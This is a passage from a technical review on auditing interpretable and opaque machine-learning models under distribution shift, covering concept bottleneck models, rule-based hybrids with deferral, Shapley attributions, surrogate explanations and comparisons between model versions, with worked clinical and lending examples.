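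A language model could also supply a reason for each new rule, such as a change in treatment, which seems to be what Haug and colleagues ask for. But it can write a convincing reason for a bad rule, so somebody would have to check each reason against the hospital's records. None of this work tests how well language-model rules perform after a shift, so the evidence for them is limited to their readability and their accuracy on data that have not shifted.

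### The cost of auditing every version

Frequent updates can make even small models time-consuming to audit. The longest stream in Gower-Winter and Krempl's tests has 581,012 cases, so refitting every 50 cases produces about 11,620 trees. If each tree had only 16 leaves and an auditor spent one minute on each leaf, reading them all would take about 3,100 hours. Ajarra and Basu suggest that three months is realistic for a full audit, which would allow only four versions a year.

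The auditor may not need to review the whole tree again after each update. Two trees with 16 leaves each can overlap in at most 256 regions, so a computer can list every region where their predictions differ. If only the lactate cut-off changes, from 2.0 to 2.3, only patients between those values can get a different prediction. Nobody can produce such a list for two large networks, which gives shallow models an advantage when updates are frequent. The advantage shrinks if the new tree uses a different test at the root, because most regions may then have changed.

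The hospital could keep these comparisons in a log, with the evidence and the reason for each change. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) tests a related idea for cases where an organisation deliberately changes the definition of what it wants to predict. Suppose a bank lowers the amount above which it calls a payment suspicious from 5,000 to 3,000. Only payments between the two amounts need new labels. Lamaakal's system compares the old and new definitions, finds the stored records that the difference could affect, relabels those it can, and passes unclear ones to people. It then updates the model that predicts the labels.

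In his tests, the system had to reprocess only 14.7% of the stored records. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining, and the updated models were 92.3% accurate. But the method relied on the bank knowing exactly which clauses it had amended, and a hospital facing a new disease has no such list. The log also covers only the definition. The predictive model may be opaque and can change in ways the log doesn't record.

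Small changes can add up. If a lender may skip the full audit whenever an update changes the difference in approval rates by less than one percentage point, 20 updates could change it by almost 20 points without a full audit. The log therefore has to record how each version differs from both the previous version and the last fully audited one.

Keeping old versions can save some of the work. Lamaakal's system stores earlier definitions and models in case they become relevant again. A hospital whose patients change every flu season could bring back last winter's decision tree, which an auditor has already read. The auditor would still have to check the tree's alerts on this winter's patients.

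## Can readable rules and an adaptive network be combined in one model?

An auditor would have less to reread after each update if the rules stayed fixed and only a separate part of the model changed. In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho and colleagues freeze a small decision tree and train a neural network to predict which of its leaves a patient belongs in. Other researchers use readable rules for the easy cases and send the rest to an opaque model.

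### Named concepts inside a network

Tree of Concepts is a concept bottleneck model, a network in two parts. The first part predicts concepts that people have names for, and the second predicts the outcome from those concepts. Given a knee X-ray, the first part might estimate whether there are bone spurs, and the second might use that estimate to grade the patient's arthritis. If the network misses a spur, a radiologist who sees it can set that concept to "present", and the second part recalculates the grade.

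*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists the usual tests of such a model, which are how accurately it predicts outcomes and concepts, and whether its outcome predictions improve as experts correct more concepts. The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in every training case, or find another model that can.

### A frozen tree supplies the concepts

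Cho and colleagues avoid this cost by taking the concepts from a decision tree:

1. They fit a tree of depth four to the first slice of data, with at least 50 training cases in each leaf, and never change it again.
2. Each of its leaves, of which there are at most 16, becomes a concept. The leaf that patient $x$ reaches is $z(x)$, so the tree itself labels every patient.
3. A network with two hidden layers takes the patient's original features and gives a probability for each leaf.
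4. A linear layer, the head, turns those numbers into a prediction of the outcome.
5. When a new slice of data arrives, they update the network and the head. Half of each training batch comes from the new slice and half from stored older cases, a technique called replay.

If $f_\phi$ is the network, $g_\psi$ the head and $y$ the outcome, the updates minimise

$$\mathcal L(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\phi(x),\, z(x)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g_\psi(f_\phi(x)),\, y\big).$$

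CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The first term, the concept loss, penalises the network for choosing the wrong leaf. The second, the label loss, penalises the whole model for predicting the outcome badly. Cho and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

Suppose a tree has four leaves, and a 76-year-old patient arrives with a lactate of 1.9. The numbers here are invented.

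| Leaf | Rule | Network's probability | Head's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate under 2.0, aged 75 or under | 0.05 | −3 |
| 2 | Lactate under 2.0, aged over 75 | 0.60 | −2 |
| 3 | Lactate 2.0 or more, normal blood pressure | 0.30 | −1 |
| 4 | Lactate 2.0 or more, low blood pressure | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The patient belongs in leaf 2, and the network gives that leaf the highest probability. The head multiplies each leaf's probability by its weight and sums the results, giving log-odds of −1.625, or a 16% risk of death. If she dies, the concept loss is $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ and the label loss is $-\ln 0.165 = 1.80$.

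An update can reduce the label loss by raising the head's weight for leaf 2, which raises the predicted risk of everyone the network places there. It can also change the network so that it assigns this patient more strongly to leaf 4. That raises her predicted risk but increases the concept loss, because she doesn't belong in leaf 4. Either way, leaf 2 still means a lactate under 2.0 and an age over 75, whereas the Dynamic Model Tree can replace its questions as data arrive.

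### Scores on old and new data

Cho and colleagues tested four sequences of updates. They divided UCI Heart Disease, a small public dataset, into three age groups, and the CDC's diabetes data into four. They also predicted in-hospital deaths using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one hospital, which they divided once into four admission periods and once into age groups.

The table gives past scores (stability) and then current scores (plasticity), all with replay. The scores are F1 averaged over three classes for the diabetes data and area under the curve for the other datasets. FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data.

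| | Tree of Concepts | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart, by age | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| CDC Diabetes, by age | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.48 |
| MIMIC-III, by year | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| MIMIC-III, by age | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.69 |

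Tree of Concepts has the best or equal best score everywhere, but its leads over XGBoost are small. On MIMIC-III by year, the scores on past data differ by 0.02, and each has a standard error of 0.02 from three runs. The largest lead, 0.04 on the past diabetes data, is also about the size of the standard error of the difference, assuming the runs were independent. The method seems to do about as well as XGBoost under these conditions, and much better than the single tree.

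The single tree's poor memory presumably comes from refitting it to each slice. Cho and colleagues don't describe how they updated it, but a plain decision tree has no weights to adjust, and an unchanged tree can't forget anything.

These scores also leave out how well $h_{t-1}$ does on $D_t$, where $h_t$ is the model after update $t$ and $D_t$ is the slice it has just learned from. A hospital needs this score most, because it has to use $h_{t-1}$ on the patients in $D_t$ and can't update the model until it knows what happened to them. Without this score, the experiments measure adaptation but not robustness.

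Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, did test on later patients before any update, also with MIMIC-III. They trained a random forest on patients from 2001 and 2002, and its area under the curve for predicting deaths was 0.3 lower on patients from ten years later. Much of the drop came from the hospital's codes. White blood cell count, for instance, had three codes in the old record system and a fourth in the system that replaced it in 2008. When they merged such codes and retrained every year on all the earlier data, the forest kept its performance through the change of system. This remedy is readable and works with any type of model.

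### How much of the result comes from replay?

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on new patients can undo what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Replay counters it by including some earlier cases in every update.

When Cho and colleagues ran three of the four sequences without replay, Tree of Concepts did worse on past slices than both opaque models, even though its frozen tree might be expected to prevent some forgetting.

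| Past score without replay | Tree of Concepts | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| CDC Diabetes | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| MIMIC-III, by year | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

On MIMIC-III, replay raised Tree of Concepts' past score by 0.21 but XGBoost's by only 0.04. Freezing the concepts' definitions evidently doesn't prevent forgetting in the network that detects the concepts or in the head that makes predictions from them.

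The stored cases also make up a large part of the data in two of the three datasets. On MIMIC-III, the store holds 8,192 cases, more than a quarter of the 30,000 training rows. Tree of Concepts has a past score of 0.75 with 2,048 cases and 0.68 with 512. For UCI Heart, the store has room for 2,048 cases, so it can hold all 180 training rows. A hospital in that position could retrain on everything. The diabetes data are a better test of limited memory, because 2,048 cases are just over 1% of the 150,000 training rows, and Tree of Concepts still had the best scores there.

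When Cho and colleagues fitted a new tree to every slice, the past score fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on UCI Heart and from 0.59 to 0.49 on the diabetes data. This supports freezing the tree, at least for a network that has to learn its leaves. When they removed the concept loss, the past scores fell further, to 0.67 and 0.43, and the network agreed with the tree on 60% of patients instead of 89%.

The run without the concept loss is hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues label it $\lambda = 0$, which in their formula would remove the label loss instead. If they did remove the concept loss throughout, 60% is surprisingly high, because nothing would connect the network's seventh output with the tree's seventh leaf.

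### Can the datasets support these tests?

The settings for UCI Heart don't seem to fit the data. Each leaf needs at least 50 training cases, so with 180 training rows the tree can have at most three leaves, even if it uses every row. The first slice contains only people aged 18 to 34, and the tree would need 100 of them to make a single split, an implausible number for a heart disease dataset of this size.

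With fewer than 100, the tree would be a single leaf containing everybody. Its probability would always be 1, so a head that used it would give every patient the same risk, for an area under the curve of 0.5. Cho and colleagues report 0.80 and 0.85. They may have fitted the tree to several early slices at once, which their method also allows. In that case, the tree's training data included age groups that the model was supposed to receive later.

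MIMIC-III does not include patients' real admission years. PhysioNet, which distributes the database, says each patient's dates are shifted by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200 to protect privacy. The season, weekday and time of day are still correct, according to the MIMIC documentation. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years through a separate data agreement.

Cho and colleagues use four periods, from 2001–2003 to 2010–2012, but mention only the ordinary credentials and data-use approval. They may have had the same agreement as Nestor and colleagues. If they sorted patients by the altered dates, every period would be a random mixture of years, with no change over time for the models to adapt to. They could have used the different codes to identify which record system a patient's data came from, but that would only separate the years before 2008 from those after, which isn't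 enough to define four periods.

### What the probabilities add to the rule

An image model needs a network to predict the concepts because no simple rule can calculate them from the pixels. In Tree of Concepts, at most four comparisons give the right leaf exactly, and the network only approximates them. Across the datasets, the network's most likely leaf matched the tree's for 81% to 91% of patients. For the rest, the top-ranked rule is one the patient doesn't satisfy.

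Cho and colleagues use the network because they expect it to cope with shift better than the tree's hard cuts. If the network copied the tree perfectly, with a probability of 1 for the right leaf and 0 for the rest, the head would give one risk to each leaf. The model would then be the frozen tree with new numbers in its leaves, which a hospital could make without a network by recalculating the death rate in each leaf from recent and stored patients. Any advantage over this relabelled tree has to come from information in the probabilities that the leaf doesn't contain.

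Researchers call such information "leakage". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, the information that the probabilities $\hat c$ give about the outcome $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known. Here the true concept is $z(x)$. For example, a second patient in leaf 2 has a lactate of 0.8, far below the cut-off, so the network gives leaf 2 a probability of 0.93 and leaf 1 most of the rest. His predicted risk is 12% and the first patient's is 16%, although the same rule describes them both.

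This difference makes medical sense, since a lactate just under the cut-off is more worrying than a very low one. But probabilities can also carry information unrelated to the concept they are named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from another model's probabilities that it was a 4 or a 5. According to the paper, this works because each probability depends on how far the image is from the concept's boundary, which reveals much more than a yes or no. This leakage grew as the researchers added more concepts, even random ones.

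Tree of Concepts may have an even wider channel. In the main text of the paper, the head uses the probabilities, but the appendix describes it as a linear layer on the logits, the raw scores from which the network calculates the probabilities:

$$\hat c_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

Adding the same number $t$ to every logit $a_\ell$ doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't affect the concept loss. But it changes the head's score by $t$ times the sum of the head's weights. The network could therefore use $t$ to pass its own estimate of the patient's risk to the head, and an auditor who looked only at the leaf probabilities wouldn't detect this. If the tree for UCI Heart did have a single leaf, the concept loss would always be zero and the model would be an ordinary network.

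Cho and colleagues never compare their model with the relabelled tree, but two of their results are relevant. When they trained on all the MIMIC-III periods together, Tree of Concepts reached 0.86 and the decision tree 0.78. Changing only the numbers in the tree's 16 leaves would be unlikely to produce such a lead over a tree fitted to the same data, which suggests that leakage matters. But they also report that performance changed little when they replaced the predicted concepts with the tree's own leaves, which suggests that leakage doesn't matter. They don't say whether "predicted concepts" means the probabilities or only the most likely leaf. If it means the probabilities, a relabelled tree would do almost as well and the network is hardly needed. If it means only the most likely leaf, the comparison leaves out leakage altogether.

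An auditor can still use the fixed rules to follow updates. The head for a yes-or-no outcome has at most 16 weights, so anyone can compare them from one version to the next. But if the network has also changed, a higher weight for leaf 2 doesn't necessarily mean that patients over 75 with low lactate have become more likely to die.

### Leakage when the data shift

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts almost never contains everything that predicts the outcome, so a model restricted to the list will be inaccurate. Sixteen leaves are certainly an incomplete description of a patient in intensive care. In this view, leakage is benign if it supplies only what the concepts lack and stays separate from them. With $R$ for the leftover part of the model's internal representation, the first condition is

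$$I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c),$$

so that $R$ contains all the useful information in the input that the concepts don't. The second is that correcting a concept changes only the part of the representation that stands for it. Developers can encourage both by adding a loss for wrong outcomes after every concept has been set to its true value.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a task of naming birds from photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with those concepts and 500 unnamed features was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and it was about as accurate on the concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five features with the largest weights were the same in both models. Espinosa Zarlenga offers this as evidence that the leaky model reasons in much the same way, but the extra 25 points of accuracy came from the unnamed features, and 500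 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The top five features would therefore give a reader a good account of how the model uses the concepts but would do little to explain why it is so often right.

An earlier paper had raised the concern that leakage does harm under shift. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) added random black and white dots to test images and then corrected the concepts one after another. With all concepts corrected, an ordinary bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections had replaced everything the noise could affect. Models that let extra information leak past the concepts stayed much less accurate on noisy images, because the leaked information still came from the damaged image.

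Their remedy, MixCEM, turns the leakage down when the network is unsure. It represents each concept by a fixed part $\bar c_i$ plus a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i = \bar c_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x).$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 when the concept's probability is 50%, which removes the second part, and 0 when the network is certain. At a probability of 90%, about half of the second part remains. On noisy images of animals with some concepts missing, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections than the leaky model it builds on. Without corrections, corrupting 5% of the pixels in the bird task with missing concepts still reduced its accuracy from 75% to 30%, compared with a fall from 74% to 24% for the older model. The method also depends on the network being unsure when it is wrong, which isn't guaranteed.

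Tree of Concepts has an advantage over the bird models here because the correct concept is always available. A hospital could monitor how often the network's top leaf matches the tree's without waiting for outcomes. Agreement was lower on MIMIC-III, where Cho and colleagues think the shifts were stronger, so a fall in agreement might serve as a warning. The hospital could then fall back on the relabelled tree by giving the head the true leaf instead of the network's probabilities.

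### Adapting the concepts without labels

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite approach to freezing and let the concepts change. Their method, CONDA, starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, which turns an image into a list of numbers. Each concept is a direction in the space of those numbers, and a weighted sum of the concept scores gives the prediction. CONDA adapts this model to each batch of new images without knowing their true labels:

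1. It adjusts the directions so that the concept scores for each class look as they did in training.
2. It adjusts the weights on the concepts.
3. It adds new concepts for whatever the old ones don't cover.

In place of true labels, CONDA uses the guesses of two opaque classifiers built on the same foundation model, taking whichever is more confident.

CONDA can greatly improve accuracy. In one dataset, the training photographs show water birds on water and land birds on land, and the test photographs mix up the backgrounds. This change cut the accuracy of one type of concept model from 98% to 32%, and CONDA raised it to 61%. But CONDA made a second type of concept model less accurate on three of the five datasets, for example lowering its accuracy from 90% to 85% on blurred and noisy versions of everyday images.

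The guessed labels explain most of this pattern. In 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and concept model, the adapted accuracy was within 2.5 points of the better of the two opaque classifiers. Adaptation improves a concept model that starts below them and tends to lower the accuracy of one that starts above them. A developer without labels can't easily tell which will happen.

CONDA also makes the concepts themselves harder to audit. A direction that once matched "beach" can move but keep its name, although a penalty keeps it from moving far. The new concepts have no names until another program supplies them. However, when Choi and colleagues tried the steps separately on shifts like the one in the bird photographs, adjusting only the weights worked about as well as all three steps together, or better. For that kind of shift, it seems possible to adapt a model without changing its concepts,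 as Cho and colleagues do with their tree.

### Rules for the easy cases

A model with leakage mixes readable and unreadable reasons in every prediction. A developer can instead keep them separate by letting rules decide some cases completely and sending the rest to an opaque model. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Interpretability with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, used rules this way for cases that did not need an opaque model. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) defines a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases sent to its readable part, a measure others call coverage.

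In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) build a rule list that passes any case its rules don't cover to a neural network. Their example classifies breast tumours from mammograms. The first rule calls a round mass with a clear margin benign. Three such rules decide 63% of the test cases, and the hybrid is 79% accurate, within one point of the network by itself. Everyone who gets a decision from the list also gets a reliable reason, because any other case that meets the same conditions gets the same decision, which post hoc explanations don't guarantee.

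The algorithm repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error rate among those that decide enough of the remaining cases, and stops once the list covers the intended share. Frost and colleagues prove that if some list has $k$ rules, coverage $c$ and an error rate of $b$, the algorithm's list will have at most $4k$ rules, coverage of at least $c/2$ and an error rate of at most $4b$. For example, if the best list has three rules, decides 60% of cases and is wrong about 5% of those, the algorithm will find one with at most 12 rules that decides at least 30% of cases and is wrong about at most 20% of those. The algorithm's rules can also be longer, each combining up to $k$ of the original conditions.

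*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does the same with trees. Its simplest method, which works almost as well as its most elaborate one, is to grow an ordinary tree and then decide for each leaf whether to keep its prediction or defer to the opaque model. A leaf defers if the opaque model's error rate there, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for giving up the explanation, is lower than the leaf's own error rate. Suppose a leaf holds 100 patients and is wrong about 20 of them, while the opaque model is wrong about 12. With a penalty of 5 percentage points, the leaf defers because 17% is less than 20%, but with a penalty of 10 points it keeps its own prediction.

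Schwartz and colleagues also compared this simple method with growing the tree with deferral in mind, including by exact search. On 15 real datasets, all the methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. They prove that the simple method can't be much worse than the best possible tree if the opaque model's mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of case. If the best tree that never defers is wrong 10% of the time and the ordinary tree matches it, the simple method loses at most $0.10 \times (1 - 0.20)$, or 8 percentage points. For any error rate, this limit is at most 12.5 points. The proof doesn't account for errors from estimating these quantities on a sample.

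They also applied their method to the bird photographs. A tree of depth eight decided 57% of the cases using yes-or-no concepts and deferred the rest to a network that used the pixels. Together, they were as accurate as a bottleneck model that used probabilities and had a second part with about 60,000 parameters. Unlike probabilities, yes-or-no concepts can't carry hidden distances, so the path through the tree is the whole explanation for those 57%, given the concepts. However, a tree of this depth can have 256 leaves, which is a lot to read.

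Some datasets need more deferral than others. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) use a sequence of small trees, each deciding some of the cases the previous one deferred, and XGBoost decides whatever remains. On a bike-rental dataset, this model was 94.9% accurate with at most a quarter of cases going to XGBoost, compared with 95.0% for XGBoost alone and 93.5% for a single tree. To come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, they had to defer about 40% of cases.

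The cases that reach the opaque model are also the hardest. Heile and colleagues found that its error rate on them could be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the cases the trees decide, so the people most likely to get a wrong decision get no explanation.

### How shift changes the share sent on

Frost and colleagues define coverage on the training data, and Schwartz and colleagues assume that all the data come from one distribution. Heile and colleagues report that the share of deferred cases hardly differs between training and test data when the data are split at random. None of their main experiments tests the models under distribution shift, but we can make some predictions from how the models work.

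Covariate shift changes the share of cases that the rules decide. Suppose a hybrid model uses rules for patients aged 75 or under, with 92% accuracy, and a network for older patients, with 80% accuracy. At a hospital where 25% of patients are over 75, the hybrid is 89% accurate. At one where 60% are over 75, it is about 85% accurate, even though the rules and the network are each as accurate as before. Most patients there also get no explanation, because the network decides their cases.

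The hybrid also becomes harder to audit for fairness as the opaque model handles a larger share of cases. If a lender's rules send 25% of each group to an opaque model that can fit anything, the difference between the groups' approval rates can lie anywhere in a range 0.5 wide until the auditor queries the model on some of those applicants. If the share rises to 60%, the range is 1.2 wide. But anyone can monitor the share without knowing outcomes, so a sudden rise gives an early warning that the applicants have changed.

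Concept shift gives no such warning, because the rules pass a case on based only on its inputs. If the outcomes change and the inputs don't, the share of cases passed on stays the same. A rule that gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk would still decide their cases after the hospital began to treat them at home. The share can also stay low when the inputs are very unusual, because a tree puts every patient in a leaf, even a patient unlike anyone in the training data, and that leaf may not pass the case on. In a rule list of the kind Frost and colleagues use, the same patient may match no rule and go to the network, which hasn't been trained on anyone similar either.

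Shift can also make deferral the wrong choice. In the leaf of 100 patients, the network made 12 errors and the leaf's own prediction made 20. If a new disease raises the network's errors to 25 and leaves the leaf's at 20, the leaf should stop deferring, but the hospital can't know this until it has outcomes. It could then repeat only the second step of Schwartz and colleagues' simple method, keeping the tree and choosing again which leaves defer. For a tree with 16 leaves, an auditor would have to check at most 16 changed choices, along with any new predictions in the leaves that no longer defer. The network would still need a separate audit for the leaves that defer to it.

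## Can an opaque model be audited directly, and does the audit survive shift?

If a hospital leaves its hardest cases to a neural network, somebody has to audit the network itself. An auditor can build explanations from the network's answers or study the numbers it computes along the way. Both kinds of evidence come from particular cases, so a distribution shift can make them out of date even if nobody changes the network.

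### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution splits one prediction into contributions from each input. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the share of feature $j$ as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big].$$

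Here $N$ is the set of all $p$ features, and $v(T)$ is the average prediction for patients who share this patient's values on the features in $T$. The formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in $v$ from adding feature $j$.

Suppose half of all patients have a high lactate and half have low blood pressure, independently of each other. A network predicts these risks of death:

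| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 5% | 15% |
| High lactate | 10% | 40% |

The average prediction is 17.5%, and a patient with both problems gets 40%. If we add lactate first, the prediction rises from 17.5% to 25%, or 7.5 points. If we add it after blood pressure, the prediction rises from 27.5% to 40%, or 12.5 points. Lactate's share is the average of the two, 10 points. By the same method, blood pressure gets 12.5 points, and the two shares add up to the 22.5-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average. With 50 features, calculating each share this way would require going through over 500 trillion subsets of the other features, so programs use approximations or shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

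Shapley values depend on the comparison group as well as the model. At a second hospital, 80% of patients have low blood pressure. If the auditor calculates the averages from that hospital's patients, the same patient's shares become 11.5 points for lactate and 5 for blood pressure. The network and its prediction haven't changed. Low blood pressure counts for less only because it is common in the new comparison group. An auditor looking for changes in the network therefore has to keep the comparison group fixed.

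### Describing the whole network with a simpler model

An auditor can also fit a surrogate, such as a small tree or a linear model, to the network's predictions and read the surrogate instead. The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same prediction as the network.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, point out that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong feature. Suppose a network predicts high risk for every patient whose X-ray came from the portable machine. At the first hospital, staff use that machine for all patients who are too ill to move and for nobody else. A surrogate with the rule "too ill to move means high risk" agrees with the network every time, and a doctor would find the rule sensible. At a hospital that uses the portable machine for a random half of its patients,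 the surrogate and the network agree only half the time.

Lakkaraju and colleagues look for a surrogate $E$ that still matches the black box $B$ after the worst small change $\delta$ to a few features:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement and $\Delta$ is the set of changes to consider. In the example, changing only the machine column would change the network's prediction but not the surrogate's, which would expose the mistake. A surrogate is easier to make robust than a predictive model, because the analyst can ask the network about any altered case and doesn't have to wait for a patient's outcome.

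They tested the method on bail, school graduation and diabetes records. They fitted surrogates to a network using data from one state, school district or county, then measured the surrogates' fidelity to the network on data from another. The table shows the bail results. LIME and SHAP fit simple models around individual predictions, and the researchers combined these models into an explanation of the whole network. MUSE produces rules that describe the whole network.

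| Fidelity | Original state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| One robust logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Several robust rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Across the three datasets, the robust surrogates lost 0% to 7% of their fidelity and the others lost 12% to 23%. But a surrogate that loses little fidelity can still mislead an auditor. The single logistic regression lost almost none because it described the network poorly to begin with, and even the best surrogates disagreed with the network on 22% to 29% of the shifted cases.

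Explanations of image classifiers can also get worse under distribution shift. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) tested Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, on photographs from wildlife cameras. With ordinary training, the average score for the quality of these maps fell from 0.778 at familiar camera locations to 0.584 at new ones. The average scores may include photographs that the network misclassified, which made up more than half of those from new locations. Some maps highlighted tree branches even when the network named the animal correctly, though the evidence for this is a set of example images.

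A map that highlights branches may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the network relies on branches. The researchers' next experiment partly supports the second reading. They trained a network to give consistent maps for the same animal at different locations, and its accuracy at new locations rose from 46% to 53%. If the maps had been wrong about what the network used, making them consistent would probably not have helped.

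### Using changed explanations as a signal

Later methods often use changes in a model's explanations to monitor it. Mougan and colleagues compute Shapley values for familiar cases and for new ones, then train a second classifier to distinguish the two groups using only those values. If the classifier does better than guessing, its weights show which features' contributions have changed. Otherwise, the model is using its features much as before.

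Tracking each input's average contribution can reveal changes that are not visible in the predictions. Suppose a lender's score is income plus savings, in suitable units. Among past applicants, income ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and savings from 1 to 2. Among new applicants, the ranges are swapped. The scores still run from 1 to 3 with an average of 2. But measured relative to past applicants, the average contribution of income has risen from 0 to +1, and that of savings has fallen from 0 to −1.

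The method also doesn't respond to changes that don't affect the model's predictions. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome, a test of the inputs detected the shift, but the Shapley values stayed the same. In another experiment, they changed only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found nothing, while the Shapley values clearly differed. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since they acknowledge that a test on both features together would also have found the change.

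In a test on real data, a model trained on Californians in 2014 predicted who has a commute of over 20 minutes. Among the places compared in 2018, the model's explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. An auditor can use this to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the predictions for Puerto Rico are any worse.

Attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, as does the share of cases that a hybrid model passes on. The detector therefore can't identify concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge.

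### Why has the average prediction changed?

A bank that suddenly approves more loans will want to know which applicants account for the increase. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) answers this by applying Shapley values to groups of people instead of features. For example, a tree might approve 10% of applicants without a job, 40% of those with a job and a low income, and 80% of those with a job and a high income.

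| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 60% | 70% |
| Share of those with a high income | 30% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 35.2% | 45% |

The approval rate would have been 39.4% if only employment had changed and 40% if only incomes had changed. Averaging over the two orders, as before, attributes 4.6 points of the increase to employment and 5.2 to incomes.

The groups account for the whole change when the model is a single tree, but they may not when it is a network, because a network's average prediction within a group can also change. Bewley and colleagues fit a small surrogate tree and report how much of the change it leaves unexplained. They choose the tree's splits so that the network's average prediction in each leaf differs as little as possible between the old and new data. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary ten-leaf surrogate left 73% of the change unexplained,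 while a tree built their way left 8.1%. For forests and boosted trees, they can instead use whichever of the model's own trees explains the most.

The method was tested on 250 shifts between US states and years, using eight-leaf trees, which an auditor can read in a few minutes. For every type of model, it left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average, although the figure was much higher for some shifts.

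Leaving 6% unexplained does not mean the tree has 94% fidelity. A leaf can contain both people the network approves and people it rejects, and the tree doesn't show how the network separates them. Opposite changes can also cancel. If the network's approval rate rises by ten points in one leaf and falls by ten in another of the same size, the unexplained part is zero. In the example of income and savings, the changes cancelled in the total, so the average score stayed at 2 and there was no change to explain. The method also doesn't use outcomes, so the bank can find out who the additional borrowers are but not whether they will repay.

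### Comparing two versions

When the owner updates a model, the auditor can subtract the old version's attributions from the new version's. Suppose both versions give a patient a 40% risk, but lactate's share falls from 10 points to 2 while the share from blood pressure rises from 12.5 to 20.5. An auditor who compared only the predictions would miss this change.

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) tested the idea in *Delta-Audit* on 45 pairs of models, using three small standard datasets. They measured each feature's contribution by replacing its value with a typical one and recording how the score changed. When they altered a setting that should make no difference, such as the search method of a nearest-neighbour model, the ten most important features stayed the same. Larger alterations changed the attributions a lot, but these changes didn't always add up to the change in the score. For random forests,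 the attributions changed by 36 units in total on average, but their sum missed the actual change in the score by 30. The two versions in each pair had the same training data and test cases, so the experiments don't show whether the method works when an owner retrains a model after a shift.

Explanations that give advice can go out of date when the model changes. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have led to approval, such as an income £3,000 higher. If the lender has updated its model by the time she earns the extra money, it may reject her again. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how often this happens on artificial data that change gradually. On the Hyperplane stream, whose boundary rotates, only 29% of the original explanations still led to the desired decision from a logistic regression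 after 2,000 further cases, and 35% from an adaptive tree. They had generated these explanations with a method meant to withstand model changes. On the SEA stream, nearly all the explanations stayed valid.

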